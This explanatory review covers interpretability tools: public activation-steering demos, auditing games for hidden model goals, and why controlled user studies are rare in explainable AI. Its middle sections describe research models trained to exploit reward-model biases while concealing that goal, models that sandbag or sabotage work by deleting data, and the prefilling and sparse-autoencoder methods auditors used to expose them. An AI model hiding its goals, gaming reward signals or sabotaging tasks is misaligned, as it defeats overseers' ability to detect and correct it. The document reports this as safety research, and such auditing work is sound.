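| Goodfire's preview | Llama 3 8B | Features and strength, within a cap | Launched September 2024, deprecated by February 2026 |
| Ember | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | Features and strength, by hand or with Auto Steer | Launched December 2024, deprecated by February 2026 |
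| Neuronpedia | Several open models | Features, uploaded vectors, strength and steering method | Online in 2026 |
| Steer AI | Gemma 3 27B | Any concept, at three strengths | Online in 2026 |

Image models have had similar demos. In 2025, Goodfire's *Painting with concepts* let people paint a concept onto part of a picture, drag it elsewhere or adjust its content, for example to turn a sailboat into a ship with large sails.

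### Play, exploration and finished work

Most surviving examples from Golden Gate Claude show people playing with it. Willison (2024) shared a recipe that ended with pouring melted chocolate over the bridge and adding peanuts for crunch. Many similar conversations spread on social media, according to dlouapre. They show that people understood the joke without any training, but Anthropic had already steered the model, so users had no control over the steering.

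Demos that let people choose what to steer gave them something to explore, but there are fewer public records of how people used them. In a comment under Goodfire's announcement, *Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, an early user praised the range of concepts and the clarity of their labels. This is only one comment, from someone who had wanted such a tool for a while.

The non-profit Apart Research ran the 2024 hackathon with Goodfire. *Hackathon*, a page by AISIG, which hosted the event in the Dutch city of Groningen, invited people to study features, build tools for finding them, or design dashboards, with prizes of up to $2,000. Apart has since described the event as a test of Goodfire's tools. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding* lists more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports, but those totals cover all 45 of Apart's hackathons.

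*Alignment Does Not Need to Be Opaque* describes a program that one Groningen participant trained to steer Llama 3.1 8B at noughts and crosses. Before each of Llama's moves, the program received the state of the board and adjusted 20 features associated with the digits 1 to 9, which stood for the squares. It learned by trial and error over about 200,000 steps, with rewards for good moves and penalties for bad or illegal ones. Llama then played 500 games with steering and 500 without, always moving second against a perfect opponent, so a draw was the best possible result. It drew 96 games with steering and 64 without.

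The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that steering made Llama better at the game. The program could have learned which square to choose and passed the answer to Llama by amplifying the feature for that number. In the example the participant gives, square 7 was the only move that avoided defeat, and the program strongly amplified a feature for the number seven. If this is how it usually worked, the fair comparison would be a program that typed its chosen square into the prompt. The other features it adjusted in that example had no obvious connection to the board, so the features didn't fully explain the program's choices. Because software set the strengths, the project isn't evidence that a person could have set them.

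Goodfire also said that Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs were using Ember when it launched. It said early partners were using the tool to improve results on safety benchmarks, among other things, but gave no figures. It later described a working system at Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, that uses features to detect personal information. This system reads activations but doesn't steer them.

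### What went wrong

Users' most detailed complaints concern the strength setting. On Neuronpedia, dlouapre found that low strengths usually had no visible effect on Llama 3.1 8B and high ones produced repetitive gibberish. The useful range between them was narrow, and it moved when the question changed:

| Question | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claimed to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
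| A request for business ideas | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Neither setting worked for both questions. A slider is meant to be set to a good position and left there, but this user would have had to adjust it for each message.

To look for the best compromise, dlouapre tested a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts, then tested the best one on 400 more. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 with AxBench's formula, in which a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. The steered model averaged 0.44. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower averaged 1.67.

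At least 56 per cent of the steered answers failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. This follows from the average score of 0.44, because under this formula any answer that doesn't score zero scores at least 1, so at most 44 per cent of the answers can have avoided a zero. Some changes helped, such as discouraging the model from repeating words and, as Anthropic had done, holding the feature at a fixed value instead of adding to its existing value. Prompting still did better. Its one apparent weakness was that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower to satisfy a requirement, without working it naturally into the answer.

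Visitors to Goodfire's preview had a different problem. Some features reliably changed the model's replies, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Goodfire suspected that the weak ones were fragments of concepts spread over several layers, and its tool changed only one layer. The cap on strength may also have contributed. In dlouapre's test, the Eiffel Tower feature worked best at about twice its highest recorded activation. Goodfire's cap would have ruled out that strength, although the two tools used different models and layers. Goodfire also found that one feature was normally enough to add a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several features. A visitor who turned down a single feature and saw no change could easily conclude that its label was wrong.

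Auto Steer was meant to spare users this search. For *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a user spent a week in January 2025 comparing it with prompting on ten goals, such as "be professional", with 30 prompts for each. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed the behaviour less than adding the goal to the prompt did. One steered model, asked to be more creative, began a story with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas". Combining the methods changed behaviour the most but also made the text less coherent. The user called the results a proof of concept, and Goodfire has since updated the software.

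Ramp's designers had similar trouble before they opened their demo. Their original model, Qwen 2.5 7B, slipped into Chinese mid-reply when they steered it hard towards "pizza". They switched to the larger Gemma model and generated 1,280 answers to find out where to steer it. Steering 12 neighbouring late layers at a strength of 0.55 made 83 per cent of answers unusable, while steering five widely spaced layers at 0.75 made none unusable. Visitors never see the choice of layers, but it determines whether their slider works. The test covered only four concepts and strengths up to 0.75, whereas visitors can enter any concept and choose a "strong" setting of 1.0.

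### What such records can show

The reports from Neuronpedia and Ember are good evidence that some people can find a feature, change its strength and notice when the text becomes incoherent. They also identify problems worth studying, such as how the best strength depends on the question. But both reports come from people who can write code and run their own benchmarks, so they don't show whether an ordinary visitor would recognise incoherent text as a problem, fix it or just leave.

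Shared conversations are an even less representative sample, because people share the ones that amuse them. Suppose visitors have 1,000 conversations with a steered model, and 100 are funny. If they share 20 per cent of the funny ones and 1 per cent of the rest, the public sees 20 funny conversations and 9 others. About 70 per cent of the shared conversations would be funny, compared with 10 per cent of all conversations. Shared failures could be skewed in the same way, because people find gibberish more entertaining than a slider that has no effect.

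Demos have no set task either, so successes can't be counted. Someone who makes a chatbot talk nonsense about bridges may have wanted that result. Most demos also have no comparison group. Anthropic emphasised that Golden Gate Claude was not following a system prompt, but a visitor couldn't have confirmed this from the replies. The public showings of TalkTuner have the same limits.

### Turning a demo into an experiment

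Some of the missing data already exists, because Neuronpedia saves steering results so that it can reload them quickly. With users' consent and personal details removed, a site like this could publish how many people moved a slider, which features they tried first, what strengths they settled on and how often the text became incoherent. Researchers could then calculate a failure rate instead of relying on anecdotes. They still wouldn't know what people wanted, since someone who turns a feature up and then down again may be correcting a mistake or just playing.

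A maker could find out by asking visitors to write down a goal, then randomly giving them either a slider or a text box for prompting, with the same model behind both. Independent readers would judge whether each final text met the goal. For 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who succeed with each tool. If 30 per cent succeed with prompting and 35 per cent with the slider, the experiment needs about 1,400 people per group. A laboratory would struggle to recruit that many, but a popular website might manage it in a few weeks.

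Smaller changes would help too. Neuronpedia always puts the ordinary reply on the left and the steered one on the right, so visitors know which is which. If it hid the labels and shuffled the sides, visitors could say which reply they preferred without knowing which one was steered. Assistant Axis could give each visitor the ordinary or the capped model at random, without saying which, and publish how many attempts to provoke a harmful reply succeeded against each. Visitors are already invited to attack the model, so the designers would mainly need to add random assignment and a consistent way of judging harm.

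The biggest difficulty would be that people leave early. Ramp's demo can take 5 to 12 seconds to start after a quiet period, and the wait was one to two minutes before the designers improved it. If a steered model starts more slowly than an ordinary one, more impatient visitors will leave, and those who stay may be unusually keen. The maker would need to make both groups wait equally long and include everyone it assigned in the results. People who left without a finished text would count as not having reached their goal.

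## Do internals help expert teams find hidden behaviour?

An auditing game gives specialists a task with a known answer, unlike a public demo. One group of researchers, the red team, trains a model to have a hidden goal or flaw. Other groups, the blue teams, have a limited time to find it without being told what it is. Researchers also plant faults in image classifiers so that there is a known answer, but a language model can answer questions about itself, so the red team often trains it not to reveal the goal or flaw.

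When an AI company audits a model before release and finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluating models depends on the assumption that auditors can detect bad aims. Auditing games test that assumption. In the best-known game, three teams with access to the model's internals found its hidden goal, and a team without that access failed. But the successful teams also had samples of the training data, and one of them succeeded without sparse autoencoders.

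### A chatbot that tries to please its grader

Anthropic ran this game in 2025, and Marks and colleagues reported it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden goal concerned reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, as a substitute for human approval. Its scores can be wrong, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the errors by giving answers that score well but that people don't like. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how the researchers trained a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to do this deliberately:

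1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers. It went on to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits.
3. They trained it to conceal the goal.

One of the invented biases gave the model an incentive to hide its goal of getting high scores. The documents claimed that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a chatbot's behaviour (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

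Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could use only the API, the interface outside programmers use to send messages to a model. Marks told VentureBeat that teams spend "a few days" on such audits. The table combines the two accounts.

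| Teams | Access | Result | Route to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Both found the goal | Features related to reward models' biases |
| One | Weights, training data, any text format, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | Writing the start of the model's reply |
| One | Ordinary API | Failed | None |

The teams with sparse autoencoders quickly found features about reward models and their biases, so they knew what to look for. The team without sparse autoencoders wrote the beginning of a reply in the form of the model's private notes on what not to mention. When the model continued the notes, it revealed the hidden behaviour. This technique, called prefilling, changes only the text and doesn't require anyone to read activations.

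### Internals or training data?

The game shows that experts can find a hidden goal if they have enough access, but not which kind of access they needed. Sorting the four teams by whether they had training data and sparse autoencoders makes this clear.

| | No training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| No sparse autoencoders | 0 of 1 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
| Sparse autoencoders | No team | 2 of 2 succeeded |

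Every team with training data succeeded, with or without sparse autoencoders, and the only team without training data failed, so the data alone could explain all four results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also concludes that success in the game relied heavily on samples of the data. The invented documents described the biases outright, so anyone who found the right ones could read much of the answer.

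After the game, when the researchers knew the model's hidden goal, they compared eight techniques for finding it. Analysing the data and examining features worked best, but a keyword search worked only for someone who already knew which words to try. Semantic search avoids this problem by looking for passages with a similar meaning. In an online discussion, Marks later called semantic search a good baseline in this game and took its success as evidence that interpretability is needed for fewer tasks than people had thought.

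Sheshadri and colleagues note that the sparse autoencoder in the 2025 game had itself been trained on the invented documents, which may have given it clearer features for reward models' biases. An outside auditor usually can't see a company's training data, so they would have to use an autoencoder trained without it.

The API team also had less control over the text format. Marks and colleagues found that the model sometimes revealed information about its biases when it wrote the user's next message, because they had trained it to conceal this information only in the assistant's messages. About 1.2 per cent of the user messages contained such information, compared with 11.4 per cent of completions when the model continued a passage describing the assistant in the third person. If samples are independent, 100 user messages or ten third-person passages would give about a 70 per cent chance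 of at least one leak. Both techniques need more control over the text format than ordinary chat allows, but neither needs activations.

Finally, the API team may have been less skilled or less lucky. If access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the API team. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the result might have been different for another hidden goal.

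### Later audits by people

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released it so that others could test their own tools on it. They trained their version to hide its behaviour, and it did so better than the original, revealing almost nothing when it wrote as the user or in the third person. They then examined it with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 most active features at the start of the model's replies, one was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it recommended a film for no reason or wrote numbers with needless decimals.

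An auditor might not have recognised what this feature meant, because in the original Llama model it was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes on text about AI. The researchers already knew about the biases when they found the feature. They didn't run a new game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know about them.

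*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that probes gave a human team some useful evidence about which models were deliberately underperforming, but false alarms made the probes hard to trust.

The auditing game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) had a clearer result but did not test whether internals help. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An AI agent tested these and two harmless versions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

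The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were overlooked among thousands of transcripts with milder problems. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. This is good evidence that a person can add something to an automated audit, although it comes from one expert and five models. Every step relied on what the models wrote, so the audit didn't test whether activations would have helped.

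No published trial appears to have randomly assigned human investigators to work with or without an internals-based tool. Researchers have instead compared AI agents with and without such tools.

### When the investigators are AI agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives the reasons for using agents instead of people. People can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first time. They also vary in skill, and there are too few expert auditors for a large experiment. Researchers can run an agent from scratch as often as they like, with and without a tool.

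Anthropic had an agent play the 2025 game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to finding the goal. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these results may not hold for other models.

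In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit succeeded if any of Haiku's ten final guesses was right.

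| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| A helper model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0 |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the audited model writes as the user | 53.2 |
| A helper model writes the start of many replies | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools used only text. Tools that used internals helped on some of the easier models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations, and sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

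The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The helper model wrote varied prompts and could follow hints from the agent, whereas the sparse autoencoder and logit lens showed activations from 50 general-purpose prompts. A behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a particular country might not show up in those activations. The text tools also gave the agent many more replies to read. A fairer test would run the internals-based tools on the same varied prompts.

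Newer tools have done better in the 2025 game. Anthropic (2026) built a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a written description. Agents that could read these descriptions did better than agents with baseline tools, even without the training data. This result partly fills the empty cell in the table of teams above, but only for agents.

The benefit may not extend to behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measured how well an agent could predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change what a model did. One version of the agent saw only the transcript, while others could also query the model's activations up to five times. The researchers chose three tools for this that had helped in earlier auditing games, according to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the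 work. None of them improved the predictions.

One reason may be that planting a behaviour leaves unusually clear traces. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can change its activations even on unrelated text, so a tool may detect the training itself. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be much harder to detect.

### Why an agent's gain may not be a person's

An agent can read thousands of feature descriptions, while a person might look at the first 50 and go back to chatting with the model. So a tool can contain the answer and help software find it without being much use to a human auditor, as in the missing-ages experiment, where simulated users far outscored people.

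The opposite can happen too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that agents sometimes lose track during a long investigation in ways that people wouldn't, and warns that this limits what its results show about tools for human auditors. AuditBench found that agents often failed to benefit from tools whose output contained good evidence. Some hardly used the tool, some couldn't separate the evidence from noise, and others saw the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. A specialist who had used sparse autoencoders for years might avoid all three mistakes.

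How much a tool helps also depends on how many hidden behaviours the investigator can find without it. An agent that finds a third of them by chatting with the model has plenty of room to improve. A team of experts might find most of them that way and gain little from the same tool, or might need it only for the hardest cases.

Some recent tests of agents also include too few cases with access to internals to show whether that access helps. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra searched medical models for planted flaws by sending them inputs and studying the outputs. It also received the weights of two models, but neither had a planted flaw, so that part of the test can show whether access to weights leads to false alarms but not whether it helps an auditor find a flaw.

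### A trial that would isolate the tool

The smallest convincing trial would have several human teams audit a series of models, each with a different hidden behaviour. Every team would have the same training data, time and freedom to write text in any format. For each model, a random half of the teams would also get the internals-based tool. Each team would use the tool on some models but not others, so that differences in skill between teams wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

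Suppose teams find the hidden behaviour in 50 per cent of audits without the tool and 75 per cent with it. By the formula for comparing two success rates, a trial would need about 55 audits in each condition to have 80 per cent power. Eleven teams could complete all 110 audits by auditing ten models each. This estimate is rough because audits by the same team, or of the same model, tend to have similar results. If the tool raised success only from 50 to 60 per cent, the trial would need about 380 audits in each condition.

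The trial should also include models with no hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses, so wrong guesses carried no penalty. A real auditor who raises false alarms can delay a sound model or lose the developer's trust. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) offers one solution. Its red team trained pairs of similar models, only one of which had learned a harmful behaviour, and the blue team had to identify that model.

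A trial can hold access to the training data constant by giving the data to every team or to none. If every team has it, the trial shows what the tool adds for a company auditing its own model. If no team has it, the trial shows what the tool adds for an outside auditor with access to the weights. In both cases, some teams without the real tool should get a placebo, such as features taken from a different model, because a list of plausible things to check might by itself make people search more thoroughly.

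## Why are controlled user studies so rare in this field?

Most papers on explaining AI models report no test with people. In published counts, the share that do ranges from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, depending on which papers the researchers searched and how they identified user studies. Such studies are rare partly because of their cost, and probably also because of publishing habits. Researchers also disagree about whether work on a model's internals needs user studies.

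### How researchers counted

The lowest figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable, interpretable or transparent AI. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, reported a test with people. Of the rest, 109 reported no such test and 16 were off topic. Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

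In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 11 per cent of the papers claimed to include a user study, and 56 per cent claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model.

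*Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 papers, all of which included user studies. Such studies are therefore not rare in absolute terms, but this count doesn't show what percentage of papers in the field include one.

### Why one count is 0.7 per cent and another 11

The two percentages describe different sets of papers. Suh and colleagues included any paper that used the relevant terms, even if it used explanations to make a scientific discovery. Moshkovitz and colleagues included only papers that were mainly about explainability and had been accepted at a selective conference.

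The researchers also used different criteria to identify user studies. To pass the Scopus filter, a title or abstract needed "human" or "user" just before one of a few words, such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". The search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", the term most researchers use, and any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. It also excluded workshop papers.

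Other counts confirm that the search missed many papers. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, did search for "user study" and found 220 papers from 2012 to mid-2022. If all 607 of Pičulin and colleagues' papers belonged among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3 per cent instead of 0.7. This correction is rough because the teams may have covered different years and databases. Suh and colleagues pointed out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7 per cent.

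The 11 per cent figure is uncertain too. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and disagreed with three, or 12 per cent. If Gemini mislabelled papers without a user study at that rate, 12 per cent of papers would be counted as having one even if none did. User studies are easy to recognise, so the real error rate on that question is probably lower, but 25 answers spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm that.

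The figure also depends on which conferences are sampled. It was 19 per cent in a smaller sample from a computer vision conference and 20 per cent in one from a language-processing conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

### Many of the studies are weak

User studies in this field often lack controls. Most of the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues examined had no comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and their participants and tasks had little in common with real use. Among the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' test, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many evaluations just asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*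 (2025) found that many studies didn't report who the participants were, what they did or how the researchers measured the results.

Of the 220 papers Peters and Carman examined, 194 gave no reason for their number of participants. Only 15 of the 126 purely quantitative studies reported calculating statistical power. Yet 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, by a strict criterion under which one sentence such as "users prefer diverse explanations" was enough to count. Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no evidence that those with broad conclusions had tested more people than the others.

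### Nobody has counted mechanistic interpretability separately

Most of the newer tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation patching, come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies the mechanisms inside a network. No one seems to have published a count of how many papers in this branch include user studies.

The general surveys don't show how rare user studies are in mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 19 per cent of the 617 papers they surveyed, or about 120, as mainly about mechanistic interpretability, but didn't report how many of those had user studies. About 65 of the 617 papers had one, so the share among the 120 could be anywhere from none to more than half. The Scopus search is even less informative, because it counted "interpretability" only when the word appeared next to a term such as "AI" or "machine learning",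 and so could miss a paper on the mechanistic interpretability of language models.

Even the total number of papers is hard to count. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, another large database, returned only 24 papers. Other searches returned mostly medical research, such as mechanistic models of brain tumours. Some researchers who study networks' internals may also not know that their work has this name. A count would have to start from a list that specialists had compiled by hand.

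### Cost and time

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, but describe this explanation as anecdotal. Barez and colleagues likewise call human evaluation a bottleneck.

The cost of paying participants needn't prevent a simple study, but it could rule out one sensitive enough to find a small effect. Suppose lay participants earn $15 an hour for a 45-minute session. A study with two groups of 63 people could reliably detect a benefit of half a standard deviation, and the payments would total about $1,400. Detecting a benefit of 0.07 standard deviations, the estimated average gain from adding explanations to AI assistance, would take about 6,400 people and $72,000. Researchers also have to design the task, get ethical approval and turn their code into something a stranger can use.

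Experts are harder to recruit, whatever the pay. According to an article on AIhub, the fraud analysts who tested explanations of online purchases had to take time away from their regular work, and this caused many logistical problems. In a later project, on matching conference papers with reviewers, the researchers began with a proxy task and stand-in users.

Some researchers use models instead of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without, then measures how much better the first predicts a third model's outputs. The paper justifies this by citing a positive correlation between such scores and people's evaluations. But a correlation doesn't show how much the explanations would help people, who did far worse than simulated users in the missing-ages experiment.

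### Publishing norms

User studies are almost twice as common at some AI conferences as at others, which cost can't easily explain. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) blames a publishing culture that discourages large user studies of existing methods, particularly when the methods fail, because such papers contain no new method. This fits the conference survey, in which 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution.

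Reviewers may not be the only obstacle. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls helping to organise a 2023 workshop on practical applications of explainable AI and being surprised by how few papers on applications it received. Applications aren't the same as user studies, but this suggests that inviting a kind of work isn't enough to change what researchers do. None of this evidence shows how often reviewers reject user studies, or whether they reject them more often than papers on new methods.

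### Closed models, slow tools and expert users

Tools that read or change activations are also harder to study because researchers have to run an open model themselves, since many of the best-known chatbots are closed, and the model has to respond quickly enough that participants don't lose patience. Even with a small model, DimSteer took 15 seconds to respond to each slider change. These are plausible reasons for running few or small studies, but nobody appears to have measured how many studies they prevent.

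The closest evidence is a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Ten had struggled to get the computing resources or data their explanation method needed, and 13 had trouble fitting it into an existing system. However, most respondents used feature attribution, and only four used mechanistic interpretability.

The survey also gives some support to the idea that researchers build these tools for people like themselves. The most common intended audience was machine-learning researchers and practitioners, named by 21 respondents. Seventeen named experts in other subjects and ten named non-experts (respondents could choose more than one). To check that their explanations were correct, 15 respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, and only four said they had run a user study.

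People who build a tool for their own use may feel no need for a trial because they believe they can tell whether it helps. But they can be wrong, like the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study who explained away a fault in plain view. It is also hard to predict from a specialist's experience whether a tool will help anyone else. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in another field, and vice versa.

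### Does every tool need a user study?

Suh and colleagues think anyone who calls a method explainable should have to show that people understand it. They compare untested explanations to a drug that a company sells after testing it only in simulations and on mice. Some researchers object that study participants are biased or unrepresentative. Suh and colleagues reply that the datasets used to measure accuracy have the same problems, and researchers still use them. Their colleague Hosea Siu told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that designers should test whether a system works as intended with the person using it.

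Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list "Every XAI Paper Needs Human Studies" among the field's misconceptions. They agree that a tool built for a task should improve people's performance at it. But the possible explanations are unlimited, so researchers can't test them all on people and must first use conceptual analysis and mathematics to work out what an explanation should convey. Some uses also don't depend on anyone's understanding. If a method estimates a quantity, for example, researchers can compare its speed and accuracy with those of other methods.

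Researchers can also adopt user studies too early. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that user studies are indispensable, but that researchers adopted them so quickly, without clear guidelines, that the findings are confusing and hard to compare.

The argument for exempting research on internals from user studies is that much of it isn't meant to help users. Sharkey and colleagues include scientific discovery among the field's aims, along with monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour. A probe that automatically blocks harmful replies needs to be tested on how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want more evaluation with people, criticise methods that claim to help users, not research aimed mainly at scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception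 for scientific discoveries that experts can check directly, though they think such work is a small minority.

Both sides accept that a claim to help people needs evidence from people, and that research making no such claim is exempt. They disagree mainly about how much of the field is exempt. Srinivas observes that researchers commonly justify their work by its value for critical applications or for users' trust. Work justified this way isn't exempt as basic science. A monitor that alerts a person instead of blocking a reply also needs evidence from people, because the person may ignore or misunderstand the alert.

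The comparison with drugs supports a compromise. Companies test compounds in the laboratory first, and most are never given to patients. By the same logic, a paper introducing a new kind of sparse autoencoder wouldn't need a user study, but a company selling a dashboard based on it would.

### Proposed tests

Barez and colleagues list human interpretability as one of five properties to evaluate in any method, along with, for example, stability and causal validity. They propose four tasks.

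| Task | What people do | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict the model's behaviour on new inputs | Accuracy, compared with people who have no explanation |
| Identification | Find the cause of an error | Accuracy and time, with and without the explanation |
| Intervention | Propose a fix for an error | How often the fix works |
| Agreement | Write their own explanation, for example of what a feature responds to | Agreement with one another and with machine-written explanations |

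For debugging, they measure the benefit much as Hase and Bansal did for prediction, by subtracting people's success rate without the explanation from their rate with it. For agreement, they suggest a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80 per cent of labels and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their kappa is 0.6. They may still both be wrong, so measuring agreement can't replace the other three tasks.

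The protocol compares an explanation with no explanation but doesn't include a placebo. Barez and colleagues recommend random directions as a baseline for automated tests, and researchers could easily show people explanations of those directions as a placebo. A larger omission is a task in which a person tries to get a particular output from a model. The protocol therefore suits tools that explain, but it would need a fifth task to test steering sliders.

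To reduce the cost of user studies, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose using them to check automated scores. Researchers would first test whether a score predicts how well people do a specific task with an explanation. If it does, they could use the score to compare new methods for that task and run fewer user studies. The first step is necessary because a score may not track people's performance, as the poor correlations between heat-map scores and people's accuracy show. A score that works for one task may also fail for another.

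Trials could also test what Sharkey and colleagues hope interfaces will do for auditors and chatbot users. Their discussion also raises the questions of whether engineers would work better if they could see and manipulate a model's internal representations, whether a warning when a safety-related feature becomes active would help users, and whether direct controls combined with a text box could give people more choice than text alone. The question about warnings would be fairly simple to test. One group would see warnings triggered by the feature, a second would see equally many at random moments, and a third would see none. The researchers would then count the chatbot errors each group caught and the good answers each group rejected.
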